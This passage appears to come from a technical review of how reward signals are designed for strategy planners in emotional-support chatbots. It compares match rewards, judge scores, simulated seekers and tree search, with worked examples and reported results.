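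Match rewards usually avoid this by scoring one turn at a time, with the recorded conversation as context, so every label fits the messages before it. But this trains the planner only to continue other people's conversations, not ones shaped by its own earlier choices. Rewards based on later turns are meant to correct that.

### Random noise and systematic bias

So far we have assumed that each label is a random sample from the strategies competent supporters would use. Real labels also contain errors, and some kinds of error matter much more than others.

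Suppose one label in five is a random slip, with all eight strategies equally likely. Reflection is now the label 34.5% of the time, Question and Affirmation 26.5% each, and the other five strategies 2.5% each. Reflection is still the most common label, so the best policy under a match reward is unchanged, but the planner needs more examples to find it because Reflection's lead has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 8. The match reward has an advantage over supervised training here, because the optimal planner under supervised training gives a total of 12.5% probability to five strategies that no competent supporter would have chosen in this situation.

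Systematic errors push the labels in one direction. Suppose that a quarter of the supporters who mean to reflect feelings pick Affirmation and Reassurance from the list because the two look similar. Affirmation then rises from 30% to 40% of the labels, and Reflection falls from 40% to 30%. The policy that maximizes reward switches from always reflecting to always reassuring, although the supporters still intend to help in the same ways. The switch happens once more than one in eight of those supporters make the mistake. Collecting more labels in the same way would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong policy.

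Supporters' choices of strategy can be biased, as can the labels given to those choices. ESConv's crowdworkers had to write fast, and reassurance is quick to write. If time pressure led many of them to reassure people too early, they would agree with each other and the labels would look reliable. A developer wants the distribution of strategies that competent supporters would choose with time to think, but these labels would give the distribution chosen by hurried peers.

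### Rewarding popularity directly

Asking several supporters about each turn and rewarding each strategy by the share who chose it would not change the best policy. Reflection would earn 0.4 every time, and Question and Affirmation would earn 0.3 each. The planner's expected reward would still be Σ π(*a*) × *q*(*a*), which is highest when the planner always chooses Reflection.

Using label shares as rewards gives a more precise signal than sampling labels. The reward for reflecting is always 0.4 with shares, whereas with sampled labels it is either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.24. A planner can therefore learn the same thing from fewer examples.

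GRPO could even speed up the collapse. Suppose three of six answers reflect feelings and three ask a question. Their rewards are 0.4 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages for a modest difference in popularity as large as those for a right answer and a wrong one. With sampled labels, the update would at least sometimes favor asking a question.

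Shares are more useful in supervised training, where a developer can set *q* as the target in place of a single label. Another option is to change the reinforcement learning objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing each reward by the probability the policy gave that choice, which leads the policy to choose options in proportion to their rewards. In the exam example, doing this with a match reward would give probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. That is better than constant reflection, but supervised training already has the same target, so it's unclear what reinforcement learning would add.

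### Accepting every strategy above a threshold

A threshold reward gives 1 to any strategy that at least a set share of supporters would choose, and 0 to the rest. With a threshold of 20%, all three strategies in the exam example get a reward of 1. The planner no longer loses reward for asking a question when a narrow plurality of supporters would have reflected feelings.

The reward doesn't encourage variety, though. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without a penalty, all ways of dividing probability among the correct answers are equally good, including putting all of it on one. A KL penalty should break the tie in favour of the earlier policy's proportions. If that policy gave the three strategies 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the formula for the best policy multiplies all three by the same amount, so their proportions stay the same, whereas a match reward with the same penalty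 would change them.

Training can fail to reach the target distribution given by the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested rewards of 0 and 1 on eight randomly generated base models, using simple policies that could not represent every distribution. With a weak penalty of 0.02, 99.6% of outputs were valid, but their entropy collapsed to 0.23. Other policies of the same simple type were closer to the target distribution than the trained ones. A developer who uses a threshold reward should therefore check which accepted strategies the planner still uses.

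The main obstacle is the number of judgements needed. Suppose five supporters judge each turn and the reward accepts any strategy with at least two votes. A strategy that 30% of supporters favour would be accepted only 47% of the time. Accepting a single vote would raise this to 83%, but a poor strategy that 5% of supporters pick by mistake would then be accepted 23% of the time. With ten supporters and a two-vote rule, the first strategy would be accepted 85% of the time and the poor one 9%. That is a reasonable compromise, but it would take more than 180,000 judgements for the larger ESConv release.

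Asking annotators which strategies are acceptable would probably be cheaper, because one person can approve several. The answers would mean something slightly different, though, since a supporter might accept a question that they would never have asked.

### Partial credit for a ranked list

RESCUE-BENCH, the benchmark of couple and family therapy, keeps one correct label per turn but lets a model name three strategies in order of preference. Recall@1 measures how often the model's first choice is the recorded strategy. Mean reciprocal rank averages a score that is 1 if the recorded strategy is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if it is missing.

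In the exam example, the best list is Reflection followed by the other two strategies in either order. It scores 0.4 + 0.3/2 + 0.3/3, or 0.65, on average, so even a model that knows *q* perfectly cannot average 1. But it falls short of 1 by much less than under a match reward, and the other two strategies stay on its list.

Hu and colleagues report an average reciprocal rank of 44.96% across ten models, compared with 31.88% for Recall@1. The difference implies that the recorded strategy was the second or third guess in between 26% and 39% of turns, so it was among the three guesses in between 58% and 71%. They conclude that models can narrow down the candidates but struggle with the final selection. But the figures would be the same if the models' other guesses were also good options.

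Ranking strategies is more useful for evaluating a planner than for conducting a conversation. The planner has to send one message, and reciprocal rank doesn't show when its second choice would work as well as its first. The metric also still counts only the recorded therapist's strategy as correct.

### Grading the distance from the reference

A judge model can give partial credit to a single choice. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, trained a support model on a version of MESC, the television-drama dataset, with written reasoning added. A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, compares the planned strategy with the reference strategy and scores it from 1 to 5. Ren and colleagues rescale the score to run from 0 to 1 and average it over three wordings of the prompt. They do the same for the model's understanding of the situation and for the final reply, and then combine the scores:

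reward = average of the visual, emotion and situation scores × strategy score × reply score

If the first average is 0.8 and the reply scores 0.75, a strategy score of 5 out of 5 gives a reward of 0.60, a 3 gives 0.30, and a 1 gives zero. Because the scores are multiplied, a model can't make up for a poor strategy with an accurate description of the seeker's feelings, as it could with an ordinary average.

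Whether this is fair to alternative strategies depends on how the judge scores them. The prompt combines three criteria in one score: whether the strategy aligns with the reference, suits the user's needs and is psychologically safe. It has no rule for a strategy that suits the user well but differs from the reference, so a judge could reasonably give one a 2 or a 5.

Grading by similarity also favours strategies that resemble others. In the exam example, suppose the judge gives 0.75 for choosing Reflection in place of Affirmation or the reverse, since both offer comfort, and 0.25 for a mismatch between either of them and Question. The expected scores are then 0.70 for Reflection, 0.675 for Affirmation and 0.475 for Question. Affirmation scores almost as high as Reflection and well above Question, although just as many supporters would have chosen Question as Affirmation.

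Ren and colleagues checked the judge against three human annotators, who rated 150 candidates. The annotators' strategy ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the judge's. That is good for a subjective quality, but it was calculated across all kinds of candidates. A more direct test would use only candidates whose strategies differ from the reference but are accepted by experts.

When Ren and colleagues removed the strategy score from the training reward, the model's replies became less like the reference replies. METEOR, a measure of overlap in wording, fell from 20.62 to 17.92, and the gap between the replies' empathy scores and those of the references rose from 0.36 to 0.53. Removing the emotion score instead raised the gap to 0.61. Both measures judge replies by their closeness to the references, so these results can't show whether the strategy score helped the model make good choices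 that the dataset lacks.

The human comparison doesn't depend on the references. With every reply cut to 15 words, annotators preferred the full system to FIRES, an earlier system, in 75.3% of 450 cases and preferred FIRES in 14.0%. But the two systems differ in several ways, and Ren and colleagues did not ask people to compare versions with and without the strategy score.

### Judging each step true or false

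In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer to a threshold reward. Their model analyses the conversation, infers the seeker's emotional state and selects a strategy before it replies. To train a reward model, they had GPT-4o write such reasoning and asked annotators to mark each step as true or false. Two annotators judged each example independently, and a third settled disagreements. Reflection, Question and Affirmation could all be marked true for the failed exam.

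The reward model gives 0.5 for each step it accepts, 0.5 if the final reply is at least as good as a recorded reference reply, and 1 for complete formatting. A planner therefore doesn't need to match a recorded strategy, but the comparison with the reference reply still accounts for a quarter of the points for content.

The annotators agreed fairly well about the steps, with a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for preferences between replies. Wang and colleagues calculated both figures after dropping replies on which no two annotators agreed. The 0.69 also covers all three steps together, so agreement may be lower about whether a strategy is right than about what the seeker has said.

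The reward model's weak point is spotting mistakes. It caught only 42.9% of the strategy steps that annotators had marked false. GPT-4o did much worse, at 10.9%, but most of the wrong strategies in the test set would still have earned the same credit as good ones. This is the opposite error from that of a match reward, which rejects many good choices. During training, a planner could learn to favour whichever bad choices the reward model tends to miss.

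Wang and colleagues also wanted to stop reinforcement learning from making replies repetitive. They divide each answer's reward by two factors, one that grows with its similarity to the other answers in its group and one that grows with its similarity to earlier messages. If a group contained three near-identical reflections and one question, the question would lose less of its reward than the reflections would.

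| Version of PEER | Diversity | Safety | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 62.6 | 87.5 | 74.0 |
| With the reward model | 67.9 | 96.3 | 86.6 |
| With the reward model and the repetition penalty | 78.5 | 91.6 | 88.9 |

Language models gave these scores after judging simulated conversations. The version with the reward model scored higher on diversity than the supervised one, although Wang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning tends to reduce diversity. The repetition penalty raised diversity further, and the safety score fell. Diversity here refers to the replies, so a model could score well by phrasing the same strategy in many ways. No version removes only the strategy step from the reward, so that step's contribution is unknown.

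### Writing the replies before choosing

A supporter may find it easier to compare finished messages than to compare strategy names. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentESC*, built a system around this idea. It involves no training and uses several copies of a language model in different roles:

1. Three agents in turn identify the seeker's emotion, its cause and what the seeker wants.
2. The system retrieves ten ESConv examples whose seeker messages resemble the latest one. Another group of agents uses them to propose several different strategies.
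3. The system writes a reply for each strategy. Each member of a new group starts by defending a different reply, and the members then debate, reconsider and vote.
4. A judge breaks any tie, and a final agent revises the winning reply.

For the failed exam, the system could write a reflection, a question and a reassurance, and then have the voting language models pick the message that reads best. This makes better use of the available information than choosing a strategy first, because a strategy that sounds right in the abstract can produce a clumsy message.

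Xu and colleagues report that their method produced a much more even mix of strategies than simpler prompting did. Every strategy accounted for more than 3% of replies and none for more than a third, whereas several other methods used Reflection of Feelings in over 70% of replies. Three postgraduate students with backgrounds in psychology compared the method's replies with those of a model prompted with examples and step-by-step reasoning. They preferred the method's replies in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 19%.

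The ablations suggest that the debate was not the main reason for the more even mix. Removing the retrieved examples changed the distribution of strategies more than removing the group discussion did. Those examples come from ESConv, so the recorded choices still influence the result, although they no longer determine it. The replies' scores on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the reference, barely changed, falling from 14.66 to 14.54 without the examples and to 14.58 without the discussion. As with FACES, overlap with the reference is a poor test of a method meant to find good alternatives to it.

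An example from Xu and colleagues shows that two replies with the same label can differ considerably. A parent feels trapped because keeping their job endangers their son's health, but leaving it would mean losing their income. The system expresses sympathy and suggests remote work, while the ESConv supporter asks whether the parent has any ideas before offering some. Both replies are labelled Providing Suggestions, and the researchers describe them as remarkably aligned, but to the parent they might feel like quite different kinds of help.

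### Criteria that change from turn to turn

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, don't have the planner choose from a list of strategies at all. At each turn, a model writes a set of criteria for the next reply, grouped under three headings: understanding the seeker's view, responding to their emotions, and helping them move forward. It also gives each heading a weight. A judge scores the candidate replies on these criteria, and the weighted score is the reward. (The method is called CARE, but it has no connection with the CARE of Zhu and colleagues.)

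In the failed exam example, a reply that names the seeker's disappointment and then asks what happened could score well in two categories. A match reward would have required the planner to choose one. The model assigned a weight of 0.45 to emotions when a parent blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal, and the same weight to moving forward when someone complained of a leaking pipe and an unresponsive brother.

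Huang and colleagues still used ESConv's labels in the first stage of training. They assigned Question, Restatement and Others to understanding, the three comforting strategies to emotions, and Providing Suggestions and Information to moving forward. A language model then wrote example criteria from the recorded label and reply, and they trained the criteria-writing model on about 1,500 such examples. In a later stage, they trained it on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared, giving it a higher reward when its criteria favoured the reply people preferred.

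The ablation compares reward designs by training a support model with each one and testing it on simulated seekers:

| Reward | Score | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A single score from an existing reward model | 22.9 | 1.3% |
| Criteria learned from the examples only | 28.2 | 10.7% |
| Fixed criteria with changing weights | 41.6 | 1.3% |
| Changing criteria with equal weights | 64.2 | 34.3% |
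| Changing criteria and changing weights | 91.4 | 72.3% |

Both parts of the adaptation seem to matter, and the criteria matter more than the weights. The second row is the most relevant to strategy labels. Criteria learned from examples built on recorded labels and replies did poorly, and most of the improvement came after the model learned from human preferences. Before this preference training, the model gave understanding top priority at nearly every turn. Afterwards, it put emotions first early in a conversation and understanding first from about the eighth turn.

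The model's ability to predict those preferences is still limited. On 166 unseen pairs, its criteria favoured the preferred reply 59.4% of the time and the rejected one 29.1% of the time, with ties in the rest. Training on the examples alone gave 47.6%, slightly below the 49.3% for a model with no special training, though it also led to fewer outright errors. In a separate blind test, 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology compared replies from three systems. Excluding ties, they chose the version with changing criteria 51.5% of the time and each of the two older systems about 24% of the time.

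In this approach, people compare complete replies, which are closer to what a seeker experiences than strategy names are. But Huang and colleagues reduce the three judgements on each pair to a majority vote. If 60% of people would prefer a reflection to a question, the reflection will win the vote about 65% of the time, and the model that writes the criteria will get more reward for criteria that favor it. Minority preferences can be lost here too, unless the criteria capture differences between seekers.

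## Scoring a strategy by what follows it

A developer can use the eight strategy names only as a list of possible actions and score each strategy by what happens in later turns, without treating anyone's recorded choice as correct. If a question and a reflection lead to equally good conversations, they get the same score, regardless of how many supporters would have chosen each. This would solve the problem of defensible alternatives, provided the developer has a sound way to score the later turns.

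### The value of a strategy

In reinforcement learning, the long-run worth of choosing action *a* in situation *s* is its value, Q(*s*, *a*). (This Q has nothing to do with the shares *q* in the previous section.) The value equation defines it through the turn that comes next:

Q(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + γ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the conversation after the seeker replies, and the maximum is the value of the best strategy *a′* at that point. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the replies the seeker might give.

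Take the seeker who has failed an exam again and told nobody. Suppose a judge gives −0.5 if the seeker feels the same after a turn, 0.5 if they feel better, and 1 if the problem is solved. Reassurance helps at once, but the supporter still doesn't know what is wrong, so the best next message changes nothing. A question changes nothing at first, but the seeker replies that they are afraid of losing a scholarship. The supporter can then suggest asking about a retake, which settles the worry. With γ at 0.9 and the conversation ending after two turns, the values are:

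| First strategy | Reward now | Best reward next turn | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.40 |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.05 |

A planner would ask the question if γ were above two thirds, but would reassure if γ were lower or if it considered only the immediate reward.

The planner starts with rough estimates of these values. After each turn, it moves its estimate for the strategy it used towards *r* + γ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*). The question therefore gets credit only once the planner has learned that the later suggestion has value.

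### Predicting the seeker's rating

MultiESC, the 2022 system by Cheng and colleagues, looks ahead without holding any practice conversations. It gives each candidate strategy this score and uses the highest:

score = log P(strategy | conversation) + 0.7 × expected rating

The probability comes from a model trained on the ESConv labels. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, but maximising it with that sign would favour the least likely strategies.) For the expected rating, MultiESC takes the six most likely strategies for the following turn, predicts how many stars the seeker would give after each two-step sequence, and weights the predictions by their probabilities. The predictor was trained on the star ratings that seekers gave during their ESConv chats.

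The label-trained model still has a lot of influence in this formula. A strategy with a probability of 0.3 needs an expected rating 0.41 stars higher to outscore one with a probability of 0.4.

Looking ahead raised the share of labels matched from 38.8% to 42.0%, using the merged categories described earlier. It also raised the predicted rating from 3.36 to 3.85, but some increase was almost guaranteed because MultiESC uses the same kind of predictor to choose its strategies. In the more informative human test, four graduate students took the part of seekers from 128 ESConv conversations. They preferred the full system to the version without lookahead in 46.1% of cases, and the reverse in 32.0%. The full system did better at exploring the problem (46.9% to 28.9%) and making suggestions (44.5% to 30.5%), but not at empathy (35.9% to 39.1%). One would expect this pattern if lookahead gives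 questions credit for the suggestions they make possible.

MultiESC has the advantage of learning from ratings by the support seekers themselves. But they rated only the strategies their supporters used, and their ratings rose over the course of a conversation. Suggestions tend to come late, so they may look effective partly because of their timing. Finding out what would have followed a different strategy requires a seeker who can reply to it, and most later systems use a language model as the seeker.

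### Practice with a simulated seeker

Deng and colleagues' planner, PPDPP (Plug-and-Play Dialogue Policy Planner), first learns to predict the ESConv labels. It then trains in simulated conversations, in which one language model writes the supporter's messages, another plays the seeker, and a third judges the seeker's progress. This training makes the planner more likely to repeat choices that led to better judgements.

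The judge's verdicts are the four used in the simulated success test that Zhu and colleagues ran: worse, the same, better or solved. Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues (2025), in *DialogXpert*, give these the values −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and describe their rewards as consistent with PPDPP's. They also list PPDPP's results on the 130 ESConv test cases beside those of their own system:

| System | Success | Average turns |
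|---|---|---|
| No planner | 76.9% | 5.10 |
| PPDPP, label training only | 73.1% | 5.24 |
| PPDPP, simulated rewards only | 83.8% | 4.68 |
| PPDPP, both | 84.6% | 4.56 |
| DialogXpert with Vicuna-13B, no reinforcement learning | 87.5% | 4.13 |
| DialogXpert with Vicuna-13B | 96.5% | 2.70 |
| DialogXpert with Qwen2.5-14B, no reinforcement learning | 94.0% | 3.53 |
| DialogXpert with Qwen2.5-14B | 98.8% | 2.31 |

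Label training did little for PPDPP. The planner succeeded in 95 of the 130 conversations when trained only on labels, five fewer than a system with no planner. It succeeded in 109 when trained only on simulated rewards and in 110 when trained on both, a difference that could easily be chance. The labels may still have shortened training, as Deng and colleagues intended.

This may mean that the labels are a poor guide to what helps, or that simulated seekers respond to different things from the people in ESConv. We can't tell which from success in this test, because a language model also decides what counts as success.

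### Learning long-run values

PPDPP adjusts the probabilities of strategies directly. Two systems from 2025 instead estimate the value of each strategy and then choose the highest.

The first, straQ*, uses a language model as the value estimator. According to *Self-EmoQ* (2026), which uses straQ*'s method to choose emotions for a speech system, the prompt presents the possible actions as options in a multiple-choice question, and the system takes the log-probability the model gives each option as its value. Fine-tuning then turns these numbers into estimates of long-run value, so the planner needs no separate value network.

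*EmoTrace* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested straQ* on MESC, the television-drama dataset. straQ* matched 62.1% of the strategy labels and a supervised model matched 61.7%, with results varying by about 0.2 points between training runs. A value-based planner isn't designed to match labels, so this test may understate its quality, but the result gives no sign of a large gain. EmoTrace's own method matched 64.3%. It multiplies a supervised model's probabilities by a factor that grows with estimated value, so a strategy that rarely appears in the labels needs a very high value to be chosen.

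DialogXpert does not train on labels. At each turn, a general language model picks four promising strategies from the eight, and a small network estimates the value of each from the conversation and the seeker's emotions so far. Only this network is trained, on 1,000 simulated conversations of up to eight turns, with γ set to 0.999. Using the same language model as PPDPP, DialogXpert succeeded in 96.5% of conversations, and learning the values accounted for nine percentage points of that.

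The version of DialogXpert with 98.8% success ended conversations after 2.3 turns on average, while a supporter in ESConv sends about 14 messages. Two or three exchanges are rarely enough for someone to get over a breakup, so the success rate doesn't show that DialogXpert has nearly solved emotional support. Rakib and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes ends ESConv conversations too early.

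There are also reasons to doubt that the learned values explain the results:

- Results were best when the planner ignored its learned values about half the time and explored other candidates. If the values were accurate, following them every time should have worked better.
- The rewards favour drawing a conversation out. With γ at 0.999, the verdicts "better, better, solved" add up to about 2.0, while solving the problem at once earns 1. DialogXpert's conversations nevertheless became shorter.
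- A planner trained on ExTES succeeded in 99.4% of ESConv conversations, more than the one trained on ESConv. Rakib and colleagues credit the larger training set. But their printed reward for ExTES gives 0.5 when the seeker feels the same, so either the figure is a misprint or a planner rewarded for changing nothing passed the test almost every time.

The difference between DialogXpert and PPDPP was smaller in human evaluation than in simulation. Four annotators with backgrounds in computer science and language processing compared the two systems on 20 ESConv dialogues. They preferred DialogXpert overall in 51% of judgements and PPDPP in 41%. With so few dialogues, this gap is only weak evidence that DialogXpert is better.

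### Searching a tree of conversations

A developer can also try several strategies at the same point and compare what follows. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, do this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising. GPT-4o-mini plays every role. The search repeats four steps:

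1. It follows a branch of the conversation by choosing strategies with good scores so far, plus a bonus for strategies that the model rates highly but the search has seldom tried.
2. Where the branch ends, the model rates every available strategy from 0 to 10. It then writes a supporter message using the best one, followed by the seeker's reply.
3. The model continues the conversation for a few turns, using its top-rated strategy each time.
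4. A judge scores the supporter's messages, and the search uses their average to update the score of every strategy along the branch.

Zhao and colleagues set a threshold on these scores. A strategy above it, on a path that stays above it to the end of the conversation, forms a preference pair with an alternative at the same turn that falls below it. The model then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss:

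loss = −log σ(β log *r*₊ − β log *r*₋)

Here *r*₊ is the new probability of the better reply divided by its probability before training, and *r*₋ is the same ratio for the worse reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model should separate the two replies. The loss falls when the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

This method handles defensible alternatives better than a match reward does, because it never pairs two strategies that are both above the threshold. If a reflection and a question both lead to good conversations, training doesn't make one less likely in order to make the other more likely.

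The search turned 100 conversations from ExTES into 423, with 3,113 preferred supporter messages and 8,157 rejected ones. The table shows macro F1 against the ExTES labels, followed by preference bias, for the versions that update only a small set of added weights. In the last column, the rejected reply uses a randomly chosen strategy instead of one that scored badly in the search.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Pairs from the search | Pairs with random alternatives |
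|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29.8 / 1.18 | 31.3 / 2.65 | 34.5 / 1.11 | 31.8 / 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 / 2.47 | 21.5 / 2.45 | 23.2 / 2.09 | 22.9 / 2.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.3 / 1.33 | 31.4 / 1.55 | 35.8 / 1.23 | 29.9 / 1.22 |

Supervised training on the preferred messages helped little and raised LLaMA's bias to 2.65, the maximum for eight strategies. Training on preference pairs worked better for all three models. The search clearly found more useful alternatives than random choice for LLaMA and Gemma, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Crowdworkers compared 100 replies from the preference-trained and supervised models. They found the preference-trained model's replies more satisfying in 62% of cases and less satisfying in 19%.

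This method still uses the recorded strategies. Zhao and colleagues treat the original ExTES messages as preferred examples and measure success by agreement with ExTES labels, which ChatGPT wrote.

### Tying the values of successive turns together

Preference pairs compare strategies one turn at a time. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, add a constraint that links the turns. Their method also builds a tree of simulated conversations, but it assigns each point in the tree a quantity called flow, which works like water running through branching pipes. The flow into a point equals the flow out of it, and the flow that reaches the end of a conversation equals that conversation's reward. The probability of a strategy is the share of the flow that goes down its branch:

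F(*s′*) = F(*s*) × π(*a* | *s*)

Suppose that, for the failed exam, asking a question leads to two possible endings with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, and reassurance leads to one ending with a reward of 0.5. The total flow is 2.0, of which 1.5 passes through the question, so the planner should ask a question 75% of the time and reassure 25% of the time. Flow matching keeps good alternatives in use, whereas a planner that maximised reward would always ask.

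However, the exact solution adds up the rewards below a strategy instead of averaging them, so a branch gains probability by having more endings. Three poor endings worth 0.3 each would together receive more flow than a single good one worth 0.8. A search that explores high-probability strategies more thoroughly could therefore make them even more probable.

Zou and colleagues approximate the solution. They calculate the flow at each point by multiplying the search's score by a learned correction, and training penalises any stretch of conversation where the change in flow doesn't match the probabilities of the strategies chosen along it. A typical path of about eight turns contains roughly 38 stretches, so an early question gets feedback from many later points. In use, the trained system also simulates a few possible continuations before choosing a strategy.

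Zou and colleagues started from 1,000 ExTES and 500 ESConv conversations. Their system reached a macro F1 of 63.6% on ESConv. This score isn't comparable with the figures reported earlier because the test used held-out conversations that the search had expanded. EmoDynamiX, for example, scored 60.1% on this test but 27.7% in its developers' evaluation. A high score here may partly reflect agreement with the language models that wrote the new turns.

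The ablations suggest that the supervision from intermediate turns matters most. Macro F1 fell to 47.5% without this process supervision, compared with 53.5% without tree search and 55.1% without flow balance. None of the ablations isolates the effect of training on human labels. Five annotators with training or experience in counselling preferred the system's replies in 48.5% of 100 cases and GPT-4o's in 16.3%, and rated the rest as ties.

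### The preferences of the judge

All the simulation-based systems avoid asking whether a strategy matches a reference, as a match reward does and as the judge in FACES partly does. Two of them still ask whether it was a good strategy. The judge in Chain-of-Strategy Optimization scores each supporter message from 0 to 4 on empathy, information, human-likeness and strategy, and combines the scores as follows:

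reward = (empathy + information + human-likeness + 7 × strategy) / 10 − 3

Strategy carries 70% of the weight, and the threshold for a preferred message is 0.5. If the messages on a branch score 3 out of 4 for strategy and 4 for the other three qualities, the reward is 0.3 and they fail. If they score 4 for strategy and 3 for the other qualities, the reward is 0.7 and they pass. Affective Flow gives strategy 40% of the weight.

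These judges score the supporter's messages, not the seeker's feelings. Later turns still matter because a good question gives the supporter more information to use in them. But when competent supporters would disagree about whether to reflect or ask, the judge's score determines which strategy is rewarded, and nobody has shown that this score is better than an annotator's label. With human labels, one can at least measure how often people disagree. A single judge model can consistently favor one strategy even when experienced supporters are divided, which would make its scores look reliable.

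The instructions also build in particular views of good support. Zhao and colleagues tell the model that rates strategies not to use the same one twice in a row and not to always choose Collaborative Planning, which suggests that it favoured that strategy without this instruction. Their scoring guide gives a top mark for strategies that are "numerous", although the supporter usually writes fewer than 25 words. The guide for Affective Flow includes a check of whether a strategy suits the exploration, insight or action stage of a conversation. These are Hill's three stages, so the scoring rule draws on the same helping theory as the labels.

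There is some evidence that the judges agree with human preferences. When people compared 100 preferred messages from the Chain-of-Strategy search with rejected ones, they thought the preferred message had the better strategy in 60.7% of cases and the worse one in 15.0%, with a kappa of 0.67. But the search had placed these messages on opposite sides of a threshold, so many of the comparisons were probably easy. Zou and colleagues had three different judge models score the same conversations and found similar trends. This makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of one model, but they could still reflect a preference that language models share.

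More simulation can't fix a mistaken judge. Zou and colleagues prove that the chance of the search ranking two strategies in the wrong order is at most

exp(−2Δ² / (1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂))

where Δ is the true difference between their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ count how often the search has tried each. For a difference of 0.1, the bound is 61% after 50 tries of each strategy and under 1% after 500. But "wrong" here means wrong according to the simulator and the judge. Zou and colleagues state plainly that the guarantee does not establish the external validity of the reward. If the judge undervalues questions, a longer search will only make the planner more certain that questions are a bad idea.

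PPDPP and DialogXpert rely less on opinions about strategy, because their judges assess how the seeker feels. Their weak point is that the seeker is simulated. DialogXpert uses one language model as supporter, seeker and judge, so the model may respond well to the kind of reply it tends to write.

### Seekers who react differently from people

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* tests how closely generated counselling dialogues resemble human ones. It compares ESConv with nine other datasets, including two of acted or partly regenerated counselling and several written by language models. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the emotion in each seeker message and the strategy in each supporter message. Each turn's distress score came from the emotion labels. As a check, three language models labelled 705 seeker messages from ESConv. They agreed with kappas of 0.62 to 0.68, and their distress scores correlated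 at 0.81 to 0.85.

Two of the generated datasets resemble the practice conversations used to train planners, because separate model agents play the supporter and the seeker. SimPsyDial bases its seekers on real posts from people looking for help. The study's own Dual Agent set adapts prompts designed for simulated patients.

| | ESConv | SimPsyDial | Dual Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,300 | 1,000 | 190 |
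| Seeker begins in a negative state | 95.2% | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| Seeker ends in a positive state | 67.3% | 84.2% | 19.5% |
| Seeker's sentiment never changes | 0.8% | 1.5% | 43.7% |
| Questions followed by lower distress | 30.4% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Suggestions followed by lower distress | 48.2% | 46.5% | 40.7% |

Simulated seekers in SimPsyDial recover more often than people do, while many in Dual Agent stay in distress whatever the supporter says. A planner could therefore learn that almost any strategy works if it is trained with seekers like those in SimPsyDial, or that almost none works if it is trained with seekers like those in Dual Agent.

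The last two rows matter for learning values. In ESConv, lower distress follows suggestions 18 percentage points more often than it follows questions. The gap is 9 points in SimPsyDial and 8 in Dual Agent. These are associations, not effects, but a planner learns from such differences. Detecting a difference half as large with the same confidence takes about four times as many conversations.

The study also measures how much a supporter's strategy helps predict the seeker's next level of distress (low, medium or high) beyond what the current level predicts. Some of this link could arise because both sides follow the same script, with suggestions and recovery both arriving near the end. To remove that part, the researchers shuffled strategies among turns with the same current distress and the same stage of the conversation, and subtracted whatever information remained. Six of the eight synthetic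 sets (counting two versions of one dataset separately) had a significantly weaker link than ESConv. Much of the link disappeared after the subtraction in SimPsyDial and Dual Agent, whose agents often seemed to move through shared stages without adapting to each other.

Suppose a simulated seeker tends to cheer up around the fifth exchange whatever the supporter does. The strategy the planner uses just before that point will be rewarded, and the value equation will pass some of the credit back to earlier choices. These strategies would then get high values because of when they were used, even though they didn't cause the improvement.

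When GPT-4o wrote both sides of 100 conversations, prompts that described realistic recovery moved its timing closer to ESConv's. But the link between strategy and later distress rose only from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, still far below ESConv's 0.039. Detailed instructions worked no better with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, closing less than 15% of the gap in responsiveness for each, so the problem isn't confined to older models.

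These results apply to the planners above only by analogy, because none of the datasets contains their practice conversations. ESConv is also an imperfect standard for human behaviour, because Liu and colleagues selected its conversations partly for signs of success, and crowdworkers talking to peers may react differently from clients in counselling. Even so, a developer who trains on simulated seekers should first check whether those seekers respond differently to different strategies, and whether the differences resemble those in human conversations. The planners' published results are success rates and judge scores, which can rise just as much when a simulated seeker recovers on schedule, whatever the planner does, as when the planner helps.

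## Whether the choice of strategy changes how people feel

A match reward is worth using only if choosing one strategy over another changes how a person feels. A user test published with ESConv in 2021 and several decades of research on what therapists say to clients offer better evidence on whether it does, which can't be settled with simulated seekers.

### A user test from 2021

Liu and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to chat with models that acted as the supporter. Each participant talked to two models in random order and then said which was more fluent, explored their situation better, comforted them better, gave more helpful suggestions, and offered the support they preferred overall. Liu and colleagues collected 100 comparisons for each pair of models.

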